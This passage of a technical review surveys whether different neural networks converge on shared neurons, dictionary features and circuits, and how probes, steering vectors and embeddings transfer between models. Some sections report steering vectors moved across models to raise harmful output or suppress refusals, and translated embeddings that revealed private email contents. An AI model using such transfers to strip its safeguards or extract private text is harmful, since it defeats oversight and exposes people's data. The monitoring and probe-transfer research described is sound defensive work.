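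Landau and Keren also describe a more modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations. This reading leaves open what the underlying reality is. It also fits what Huh and colleagues derive, since they allow an "event" to be a label that links observations, with no further physical meaning.

On this reading, the models in the photograph example converge toward the table of co-occurrences. The table depends on the animals and vehicles, but also on what people choose to photograph. If more people photographed their dogs and cats together, the two would move closer in the representation even though the animals had not changed. The PMI argument therefore predicts full convergence only for models trained on data in which the same things occur together in the same proportions.

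## Whether networks share individual features and circuits

Interpretability researchers mostly study a network one part at a time. They find a unit that responds to floppy ears, or a circuit that detects dog heads, and hope that other networks contain the same part. A high similarity score between two networks' whole representations does not justify that hope, even after correction for chance.

The usual scores don't change when a network's activations are rotated, but a rotation can split a feature across several units. Suppose one network has a unit for fur and another for wheels, and the two activations vary independently and by the same amount. A second network, a rotation of the first, has units for (fur + wheels)/√2 and (fur − wheels)/√2. Each has a correlation of 0.71 with fur. If a rotation spread every feature evenly over 100 units, the correlation would fall to 1/√100, or 0.1.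 The second network still has a direction for fur, but no single unit represents it.

The problem remains when researchers look for directions instead of units. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings of alignment, which are translation, where one network's features are enough to reconstruct the other's activations, and concept consistency, where the features match one to one. They trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of vision models, rewarded different properties during training, and scored the results on both kinds of alignment.

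| What training rewarded | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing each model's own activations | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| The same, plus matching features | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| All of these | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Neither property reliably led to the other. One likely reason is that an autoencoder's dictionary has more features than the activations have dimensions, so different combinations of features can add up to the same activations. The scores also agreed with human judgement to some extent. People saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model, then chose which of two sets of images from another model matched it. Their odds of choosing correctly were 2.75 times as high for well-aligned features as for features from autoencoders trained without alignment.

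### Finding a partner for each unit

The usual way to look for shared features is to run two networks on the same inputs and record how strongly each unit responds to each input. For unit i in the first network, the researcher finds the unit in the second whose activations correlate with it most:

rᵢ = maxⱼ corr(uᵢ, vⱼ).

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the two units' activations across all the inputs. The researcher then counts the units for which rᵢ exceeds a threshold. Several units can share a partner under this rule, so some studies require a one-to-one matching instead.

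*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) applied both versions to four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (58.65% to 58.84%). Some first-layer units correlated almost perfectly with a unit in another network, while others had a best correlation of only about 0.3. On average, matches were closest in the first convolutional layer and worst in the fourth. Using mutual information instead of correlation gave much the same pairs.

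One-to-one matching often gave much worse partners to units that were already hard to match. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same content. If one network represents human faces with six units and another with five, the sixth unit must be matched with an almost unrelated one. They concluded that networks share small subspaces but not the particular units that span them, as the rotation example would predict.

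### Units that recur in many models

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) uses a stricter filter, which keeps a pair of units only if each is among the other's five closest matches. The study covers eight models, comparing image generators with classifiers and other vision models, including ResNets and transformers trained with and without labels. The researchers produced 1,600 pictures with a generator, passed them through the other models, and correlated the units' responses at each position in the picture. They also grouped near-duplicates.

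About 50 shared concepts typically emerged for a given set of models and images, including heads, hands, noses, contours, shading and the colour red. It is striking that such different models share any individual units, since nothing in training requires their units to match. But 50 is few for networks with thousands of units, and the filter uses ranks, so a pair can pass without a very high correlation. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of such neurons in language models from different families, ranging from about 350 million to 14 billion parameters.

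The best source on what share of neurons different networks have in common is *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). They compared five existing copies of GPT-2 that differed in their random seed, using 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four copies. They then repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of those copies, and subtracted the second correlation from the first. A neuron's excess correlation is this difference averaged over the four copies.

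In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary. They compared models with the same architecture and training data to get a rough upper limit on how much would recur after larger changes.

The few recurring neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to words starting with a particular letter, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, and one responded to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that disabling such neurons significantly raises prediction error, and that over 80% of them remain universal at later checkpoints in training.

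The 1% to 5% share counts only features that sit on single neurons, so it is less of a problem for interpretability than it may seem. Excess correlation is low by design for a feature that both models spread over many neurons.

### Matching dictionary features

Sparse autoencoders look for features in any direction. One kind computes the strength of each feature from an activation vector x, and reconstructs x as a weighted sum:

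fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),  x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, wᵢ and bᵢ determine when feature i is active, and dᵢ is its direction. Training reduces the gap between x and x̂ and applies an L1 penalty to feature strengths so that only a few features are active at once.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used these autoencoders to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Each layer had a dictionary of 24,576 features. For each Pythia feature, the researchers found the most correlated feature anywhere in Mamba, measured over a million tokens. They found almost no similarity when they compared individual neurons in the same way.

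To help separate the effect of architecture from other causes, they also compared a second set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model and another set trained on a Pythia model with a different seed.

| What differs | Average correlation with the best partner |
|---|---|
| The autoencoder's seed only | 0.81 |
| The model's seed as well | 0.76 |
| The architecture as well | 0.74 |

The average correlation is 0.19 below a perfect match even when the network is unchanged. Retraining the network lowers it by a further 0.05, and replacing the transformer with Mamba by only 0.02. These figures suggest that the tool causes more of the mismatch than differences between the networks do, although correlations can't be divided neatly into causes. Over 60% of Pythia's features matched a Mamba feature about as well as they matched one in the second Pythia model, and the matched features were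 at similar relative depths.

The average may slightly overstate how well Mamba's features match Pythia's, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidates. Wang and colleagues report, however, that searching in the opposite direction supports the same conclusion. A bigger concern is that the closest matches were mostly between simple features. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a partner with a correlation above 0.95, but most features in pairs that close were active on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Both models receive the token itself as input, so agreement on these features is weak evidence about what training does. More complex features mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and some of these pairs responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Features that scored below about 0.2 were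 mostly uninterpretable.

### Different dictionaries from the same network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured more strictly how much sparse autoencoders differ between training runs. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same activations in the same order and changing only the random seed. They then paired the features one to one, once by the weights that detect features and once by the directions used for reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

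Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each still appeared in none of the others, and the curve that best fitted the decline in this fraction levelled off above zero. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

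Features found in more dictionaries were easier to interpret on average, but many that appeared in only one also had good explanations. One of these detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A dictionary trained on the same network with a different seed had no similar feature.

This is consistent with the average of 0.81 that Wang and colleagues found, because a feature can have a well-correlated partner without passing a one-to-one test on its weights. The autoencoders also differed. Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more, and earlier studies of L1 autoencoders with smaller dictionaries had found over 90% of features shared between seeds.

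If two dictionaries for one network share 42% of their features, finding 42% in common between two networks is no evidence that the networks differ. A cross-model study therefore needs the same-network figure as a baseline, obtained with the same autoencoder and matching rule. It is less clear what we can infer about the network itself from this instability. Perhaps there is a definite set of features and each dictionary finds only some of them. Paulo and Belrose instead favour the view that a dictionary is one of many useful ways to divide up the activations. In that case, we can't say whether two networks have the same features without first choosing a method for listing them.

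The tools used to compare models can also create agreement between them. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that gives two models a common set of features by adding together what it reads from each. Dhimoila and colleagues found a concept-consistency score of 0.79 for this combined reading, but 0 when they read each model separately.

### Two ways to add around a clock

Circuits are harder to match than features because a researcher first has to work out what each network computes. The clearest comparisons use modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. On a clock, for example, p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

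Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this task with p = 59. The networks they analysed most closely placed the numbers around circles:

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k.

One method, the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, adds the angles of the two points by multiplying their coordinates. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The score for each possible answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer.

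The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The average of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, about a quarter of the way out from the centre, at 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30° and the answer 1. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for each answer is

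|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, the average is the centre of the circle and has no direction, so the method fails. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p = 59, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

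Both methods can give perfect accuracy, but they differ in how the network's scores depend on the distance between the two numbers. In a network with constant attention, which always gives both numbers equal weight, the scores depended strongly on distance, but in a network with ordinary attention, the correct answer's score hardly did. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network, accuracy fell to 32.8%, with errors concentrated at particular distances. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

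They also mixed the two kinds of attention in varying proportions. Networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a larger share. This architectural change did not affect accuracy but seemed to change the algorithm.

These two methods did not account for every network. By a strict test, only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. These results fit poorly with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which describes the circle as a robust pattern across studies of modular addition.

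### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms, and describes both as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. If it also leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, it must be 7.

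A prime such as 59 cannot be split up in this way, but a network can do something similar. Each neuron responds in a wave of some frequency and is active only for answers that are close together at that frequency. Neurons of several frequencies together single out one answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough to separate the right answer from the others. The number of frequencies they found grew at about that rate in networks of the Clock and Pizza designs and in networks without attention.

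Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not arise naturally. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the neurons just after attention, one frequency at a time. A true Clock should produce a circle there, but in both networks the activations filled a disc, the shape that comes from averaging points on a circle. Two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks, with either kind of attention, showed nearly the same pattern.

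This is good evidence that the two networks start the calculation in the same way. But one network's outputs depended far more on the distance between the numbers than the other's did. The networks could share the first step and use its result differently in later steps.

A third design, a network without attention that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, produced a different shape. Its activations formed a torus (the surface of a ring), which needs four directions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same family because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. That standard is generous, because the torus keeps the two numbers separate while the disc puts every pair of opposite numbers at its centre, so a tool built to read one would not work unchanged on the other.

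Some disagreement comes from how researchers interpret the circuits. McCracken and colleagues describe two teams that studied networks trained under identical conditions to combine permutations (reorderings of a list). One team explained the networks with a generalised version of the Clock, while the other found a different mechanism, based on groups of related permutations.

### The same algorithm in different neurons

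Most of these networks learned by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight affects the error. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning rule but kept the same task, addition with p = 31. Every rule that led to generalisation produced the same wave-based algorithm. Networks trained with the other rules only memorised the training examples, and the researchers left them out of the comparison.

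The number of neurons that carried out the algorithm varied a lot. To measure it, Sager and colleagues took the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and computed

effective number of neurons = (Σⱼ aⱼ)² / Σⱼ aⱼ².

If two of four neurons have outgoing weights of size 1 and the others have none, the measure gives 4/2 = 2 neurons in use. In a layer of 256 neurons, a network trained by backpropagation with the Adam optimiser used about 154. A network trained by deep feedback control, which replaces the usual error signal with one from a controller that steers the output towards the target, used about 235. When the researchers kept Adam but gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size, the figure rose to 254 and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Changing the random seed made little difference.

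An explanation of the algorithm would therefore apply across these networks, but a list of the neurons involved would not. The difference also affects how the networks respond to intervention. The spread-out networks were more robust to the loss of random neurons, while the concentrated ones kept working after heavier pruning and learned subtraction about twice as fast.

### Induction in a transformer and in Mamba

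Modular addition is a toy problem, and its circuits may be unusually easy to compare. Wang and colleagues also compared a circuit, called the induction circuit, in language models trained on ordinary text. If a passage contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", a model can predict "Curie" by finding the earlier "Marie" and copying what followed. Researchers have found the same circuit in many transformers. One attention head records at each position which token came before, and a second head uses that record to find the token after the earlier "Marie" and copy it.

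Mamba has no attention heads, so it cannot use this exact circuit. To find what it does instead, Wang and colleagues used path patching. They ran the model on a passage with one of the two names changed, copied selected activations from that run into a run on the original passage, and measured how much the score for "Curie" fell. Replacing the state in layer 17 of 24 had by far the largest effect. A convolution over neighbouring tokens combines "Marie" and "Curie" before that state, and the model stores the pair until "Marie" appears again.

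Both models thus store a token together with the one before it and look up the pair later. Wang and colleagues call this the same algorithm, though they judged the match by inspection and did not measure it. The models use different components, and the transformer stores the pair at the position of "Curie", while Mamba stores it one token later. The researchers saw the same delay in a preliminary look at a second task and do not know its purpose.

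## Moving probes, steering vectors and embeddings from one model to another

Suppose a probe detects harmful requests in one language model. If another model has the same feature, the probe should be useful there too, although the feature probably lies along a different direction. Moving the probe and measuring how well it works is a more practical test of convergence than computing a similarity score, because it shows how much existing work researchers can reuse.

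Researchers can move a probe, steering vector or embedding from one model to another in three ways. In refitting, they apply the same method to the new model from scratch, using labelled examples, so only the method carries over. In paired mapping, they run the same inputs through both models, work out how the two sets of activations are related, and use that relation to move the finished tool. In unpaired mapping, they have activations from both models but on different inputs, and have to work out how the two sets correspond.

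Successful refitting is the weakest evidence of convergence, because it only requires both models to encode a property in a form the method can find. Successful unpaired mapping is the strongest, because it works only if the two sets of activations are so similar in shape that their parts can be matched by shape alone.

### Refitting transformer tools on recurrent models

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) took three tools from research on transformers and refitted them on two recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV.

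One tool was a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. To find it, they show the model pairs of multiple-choice answers, one with the behaviour and one without, and subtract the average activations:

v = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it.

Paulo and colleagues tested steering on seven behaviours, such as accepting changes to oneself and refusing requests. They steered a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and had little effect on some behaviours in either model. Steering Mamba's recurrent state also worked. Steering both the state and the activations had a slightly larger effect, but less than the sum of the two separate effects.

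The tuned lens is a small map, fitted separately for each layer, that predicts the next token from that layer's activations. These predictions improved steadily with depth in Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers.

The last tool was a probe for correct answers that a model does not give. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect probe). Averaged over 11 tasks, one common kind of probe reached 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM. A detector meant to flag the Bob prompts reached 0.79 in Mamba and 0.84 in BTLM.

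All these tools need only a layer's activations, which every network has. Circuit methods depend more on how a network is wired, and Paulo and colleagues did not test them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that circuit descriptions written for transformers do not carry over directly to Mamba, RWKV or convolutional networks. In recurrent models, for example, researchers still have to work out how to trace causes through successive updates of the state. Wang and colleagues found an induction circuit in Mamba, but they had to discover which components carried it out.

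### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

The simplest form of paired mapping needs no trained map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, start from the observation that two training runs often produce different coordinates but similar angles between inputs. They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its similarity to each of them:

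r(x) = (cos(e_x, e_a₁), cos(e_x, e_a₂), …, cos(e_x, e_aₙ)).

Here e_x is the activation vector for input x, e_a₁ is the vector for the first anchor, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

Suppose the anchors are the dog, wolf and lorry from the earlier example, in which network C was a rotated copy of network A. The original places the dog at (4, 1) and the copy places it at (1.6, 3.8). A new photograph of a cat lies at (3, 1) in the original and (1, 3) in the copy. The cosine between the cat and the dog is

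(3 × 4 + 1 × 1) / (√10 × √17) ≈ 0.997

in the original, and

(1 × 1.6 + 3 × 3.8) / (√10 × √17) ≈ 0.997

in the copy. The cosines with the wolf and the lorry are 0.965 and 0.316 in both. Both networks therefore describe the cat as (0.997, 0.965, 0.316), and a classifier trained on such descriptions from one network can use those from the other.

The method does not correct for stretching. If a third network doubled the first coordinate of every point in the original, the cosine between the cat and the lorry would fall from 0.316 to 0.164. How well the method works on real networks therefore depends on how closely the angles between points match from one network to the other.

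Moschella and colleagues tested it on four language encoders: ELECTRA, RoBERTa and two versions of BERT. They trained a classifier on one encoder's anchor descriptions, then connected it to another encoder without further training. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 100.

| Task | Anchors, same encoder | Anchors, different encoder | Raw activations, different encoder |
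|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 88.1 | 75.9 | 21.5 |
| Topic of an article | 97.4 | 80.5 | 7.0 |
| Positive or negative review | 85.1 | 72.4 | 49.6 |

Changing the encoder lowered scores by 12 to 17 points. The drop was larger for images. A classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet scored 78.9 with its original encoder, a vision transformer, 44.7 and 48.3 with two other vision transformers, and 30.8 with RexNet, a convolutional network. With 20 broad classes from CIFAR-100, the score fell only from 91.9 to 76.8 when RexNet replaced the original encoder. This smaller drop fits the evidence that models represent coarse categories more similarly than fine details, although broad classes are also easier to tell apart.

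Anchors have since worked well for probes in larger language models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and units per layer, so a probe trained on one can run on the other without conversion. On trivia questions, probes moved this way had an average AUROC of 48.0 out of 100, no better than guessing. With 300 anchors, the average was 94.0, close to the 96.6 for probes trained and tested on the same model. The models encoded much the same information in incompatible raw coordinates.

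### Steering one model with another's vector

Researchers can also fit a map directly to paired activations, which are the two models' activations on the same texts. If X contains the source model's activations and Y the target's, the best linear map T minimises ‖Y − XT‖, and a steering vector v from the source becomes vT in the target.

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for eleven concepts and three chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. The table gives some of its results for steering Llama 3.1 8B. The first row is the share of outputs that a classifier judged harmful. The last row is how often the outputs used gendered words, which steering was meant to reduce. The other rows are the probability the model gave to answers that showed the behaviour.

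| Concept | No steering | Llama 3.1's own vector | Vector from Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 4% | 100% | 98% |
| Preference for short-term reward | 61.9% | 90.5% | 90.1% |
| Accepting correction | 81.6% | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| Hallucination | 33.3% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Gendered words | 92% | 36% | 54% |

Vectors moved from another model usually worked about as well as the target model's own vectors. When the target model's own vector had no effect, as for hallucination, the moved one had no effect either.

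Some of this close match may come from the method. Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same texts that defined the steering vector. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, a linear map can usually reproduce the target model's activations on those texts exactly. If the steering vector is an average difference between those activations, the transferred vector will then be identical to the native one, even if the two models have little in common. Huang and colleagues also found that a map fitted on texts about one concept could transfer vectors for different concepts, which is better evidence of shared structure. They also steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with vectors from a 0.5-billion-parameter one.

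*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports similar results within model families. Steering vectors from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models worked in the 8-billion-parameter model, and vectors also transferred between GPT-2 models. In most cases, a transferred vector had a similar effect to a vector from the target model itself.

The choice of layers also matters. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) lets several layers in one model correspond to several in the other, and uses this to move vectors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. On all three datasets, these vectors worked much better than ones moved by other methods, the best of which matched layers at the same relative depth.

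### Dictionaries, probes and rare languages

Moving a whole sparse autoencoder is harder than moving one vector, because thousands of features have to survive the move. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried this between small and large models of the same family. They fitted one map from the small model to the large one (T↑) and another back (T↓), both linear apart from a constant shift, and trained the two to undo each other. The autoencoder for the large model is then

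SAE_large(h) = T↑(SAE_small(T↓(h))).

It converts the large model's activations to the small model's coordinates, finds the features there, and converts the reconstruction back.

| Models | Variation unexplained in the small model | Variation unexplained after moving to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 160M | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-2, small to medium | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | 21% | 42% |

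One reason for the loss is that the moved autoencoder can only use as many dimensions as the small model has. Still, when Chen and colleagues trained it further on the larger Pythia model, it explained about 90% of the variation with 30% to 50% less computation than an autoencoder trained from scratch.

Probes lost less performance when moved between models. On eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model's activations was about as accurate on the larger model as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features did worse on code and language identification, but retraining them on the moved features recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

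Chen and colleagues also moved steering vectors that make Gemma 2 reply in another language. The table shows how often the 2-billion-parameter model replied in the intended language.

| Language | Model's own vector | Vector from the 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% |
| French | 83% | 77% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% |
| Polish | 62% | 18% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% |

Over all 20 languages, the average was 54% with native vectors and 29% with moved ones. In the opposite direction, from the smaller model to the larger, the averages were 32% and 22%. But a moved vector can work better than a native one. The larger model replied in French 9% of the time with its own vector and 69% with the smaller model's.

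Vectors transferred better for languages that are common in web text, which was also used to fit the maps. A map fitted on text with little Hungarian may transfer Hungarian vectors poorly even if both models represent the language in the same way. Chen and colleagues suspect a similar cause for their weaker results when steering chat models to follow formatting instructions, because the web text lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. Such gaps would be a problem for safety research, where the behaviours of most interest may be rare in the text used to fit a map.

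A feature's role can also change when it is moved to another model. One feature deactivated an attention head in the small GPT-2 model. In the medium model, it did the same but also had the opposite effect, which Chen and colleagues could not explain.

A map may be unnecessary between models that share an ancestor. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models and used them unchanged on two descendants of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. Further training had rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate test set. The probes' success, compared with the failure between Llama and Mistral, suggests that shared coordinates come largely from shared weights. The probes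 also kept their flaws, flagging 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Translating embeddings without paired data

A text embedding is a single vector for a whole passage, which search systems use to find passages with similar meanings. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated embeddings between models without knowing which vectors came from the same text. Their method, vec2vec, starts with a million embeddings from each model, made from different passages of the same dataset. It then trains a translator with several goals:

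1. A small network converts each model's embeddings to a shared space, a common network processes them, and another small network converts the result to either model's coordinates.
2. Other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
3. An embedding that goes to the other model's space and back must return to where it started.
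4. The dot products between embeddings must stay the same after translation.

Fooling the discriminators only makes the translated embeddings resemble the other model's embeddings as a group. A translator could do that while putting passages about dogs where the other model puts passages about lorries. The other goals make such a mistake less likely. When Jha and colleagues removed the third or fourth goal for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to 0%.

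Accuracy here means how often the real embedding closest to a translated one came from the same text. Three of the five main embedding models were built on BERT, and their embeddings matched one another at least 99% of the time without translation. The real test of translation is therefore between models built on different networks, where accuracy without translation was 0%.

| Texts or models | Number of candidates | Accuracy after translation |
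|---|---|---|
| Texts from the training dataset | 8,192 | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1% to 60% |
| To or from CLIP, texts from the training dataset | 8,192 | 0% to 72% |

The results for familiar text are remarkable because the method uses only the shape of the two sets of points. The translated embeddings also kept some of the texts' meaning. For some pairs of models, an existing tool for reconstructing text, applied to these embeddings, revealed information about up to 80% of a set of company emails.

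The results on medical records show that the translation is much less reliable on text unlike its training text, although even 1% is far above chance with 8,192 candidates. The results for CLIP are weak even though the test used only text. When Jha and colleagues searched for photographs using translated caption embeddings, the right photograph was among the top 16 of 5,000 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own embeddings.

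Training was also unstable. For two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training time, compared with 14 of 15 for two models built on BERT. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs, but someone with no paired data could not measure accuracy and would need another way to tell good runs from bad ones.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) removes much of this instability with a simpler method. It groups each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and measures how similar each cluster is to the others in the same model. If cluster 3 in one model has about the same pattern of similarities as cluster 11 in the other, the two probably contain texts on the same theme. After many repetitions, the method uses the matched clusters as anchors to roughly match individual embeddings. It then finds the rotation that best fits these matches, applies it, finds closer matches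 and repeats.

This took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor and needed about 60,000 embeddings, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor and needed two million. Accuracy was 96% to 100% for all 20 directions between the five models. Dar found occasional failures for one pair of models, but accuracy was still about 90% in those runs.

Because the final map is close to a rotation, its success is good evidence of shared geometry. The geometries were not identical, however. The right text was usually the closest candidate, but the average cosine between a translated embedding and the correct one was only 0.49 to 0.71 after centring.

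These results do not show that researchers could move a probe or steering vector without paired data. Both methods translate finished embeddings, which models learn to arrange by meaning, and activations inside a model may be harder to match. All the models tested were transformers. Koepke and colleagues note that successful attempts to match images to text without paired data used restricted datasets, and argue that these successes do not extend to realistic data.

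### What a new system has to provide

The three approaches require different things of a new model.

| | Refitting | Paired mapping | Unpaired mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Activations on chosen inputs | Activations on chosen inputs | A large sample of existing vectors |
| Inputs | Labelled examples of the property | The same inputs for both models | Different inputs of a similar kind |
| Way to check the result | Further labelled examples | Labelled examples or a test of behaviour | Some known pairs, or a task with known answers |

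Steering also requires the ability to change the new model's activations while it runs. Paired mapping requires that both models can process the same inputs or corresponding ones, such as a sentence and its translation.

The main advantage of paired mapping is that the shared inputs don't have to include the property of interest. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026), for example, fits a map between two image generators using only harmless prompts, then uses it to transfer a direction for unsafe content from one to the other. Researchers therefore need unsafe examples for the new model only to check the result.

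Adding any large vector can disrupt a model, so a change in behaviour alone doesn't show that a moved steering vector works as intended. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) moves directions linked to misbehaviour that spreads from narrow fine-tuning. It compares each one with a random direction, a perpendicular direction, and a direction from the wrong layer or model, all of the same length. A moved direction counts as specific only if every control reduces the misbehaviour by less than half as much as it does.

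When a moved tool fails, the new model may lack the feature, or the map may be poor for those inputs. Refitting the tool on the new model can help distinguish these causes. If the refitted tool works where the moved one failed, as native vectors did for Hungarian, the new model has the feature and the map is the more likely problem.

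## Whether similar representations mean similar behaviour

If a probe for a property works in two models, both encode that property, but they may use it differently. Suppose the last layer of each of two chat models has a single unit, and its activation is the same in both models, positive for harmful requests and negative for harmless ones. One model multiplies the activation by 2 to get its score for refusing, and the other multiplies it by −2. The first model refuses exactly the requests that the second answers, although every similarity score for the layer is perfect.

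Networks can also have different representations but behave the same. In two-layer linear networks, Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden layer's points in the shape of an elephant without changing any output. They also proved that the task determines the geometry of the representation if the network's outputs must withstand small random changes to its weights. Requiring the network to withstand noise in its inputs, or to have low error on new examples, does not restrict the geometry in this way.

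These cases are consistent with Almudévar and Ortega's result that representations with the same information about the input agree on every task whose answer the input determines. That result concerns what a decoder could extract from the representations, not what a network's later layers do with them, so it would hold for the two chat models.

### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

*Convergence Without Understanding*, by Usama and Chang, looks for this gap between representation and behaviour in real language models. They tested 16 models from 8 families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 200 problems each in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They recorded every layer's activations at the last token of the prompt and computed linear CKA between models. The main results cover the 91 pairs among the 14 smaller models.

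The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed. The average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.645 to 0.584, and adding the two largest models made little difference. Usama and Chang suggest that attention spreads more evenly over a hard problem, which would make the models' activations less distinctive, but their evidence is only correlational.

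The average result did not hold in every subject. The difference in CKA was clear for science (0.110) and misconceptions (0.084), negligible for common sense (0.007), and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang think that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and have not tested it.

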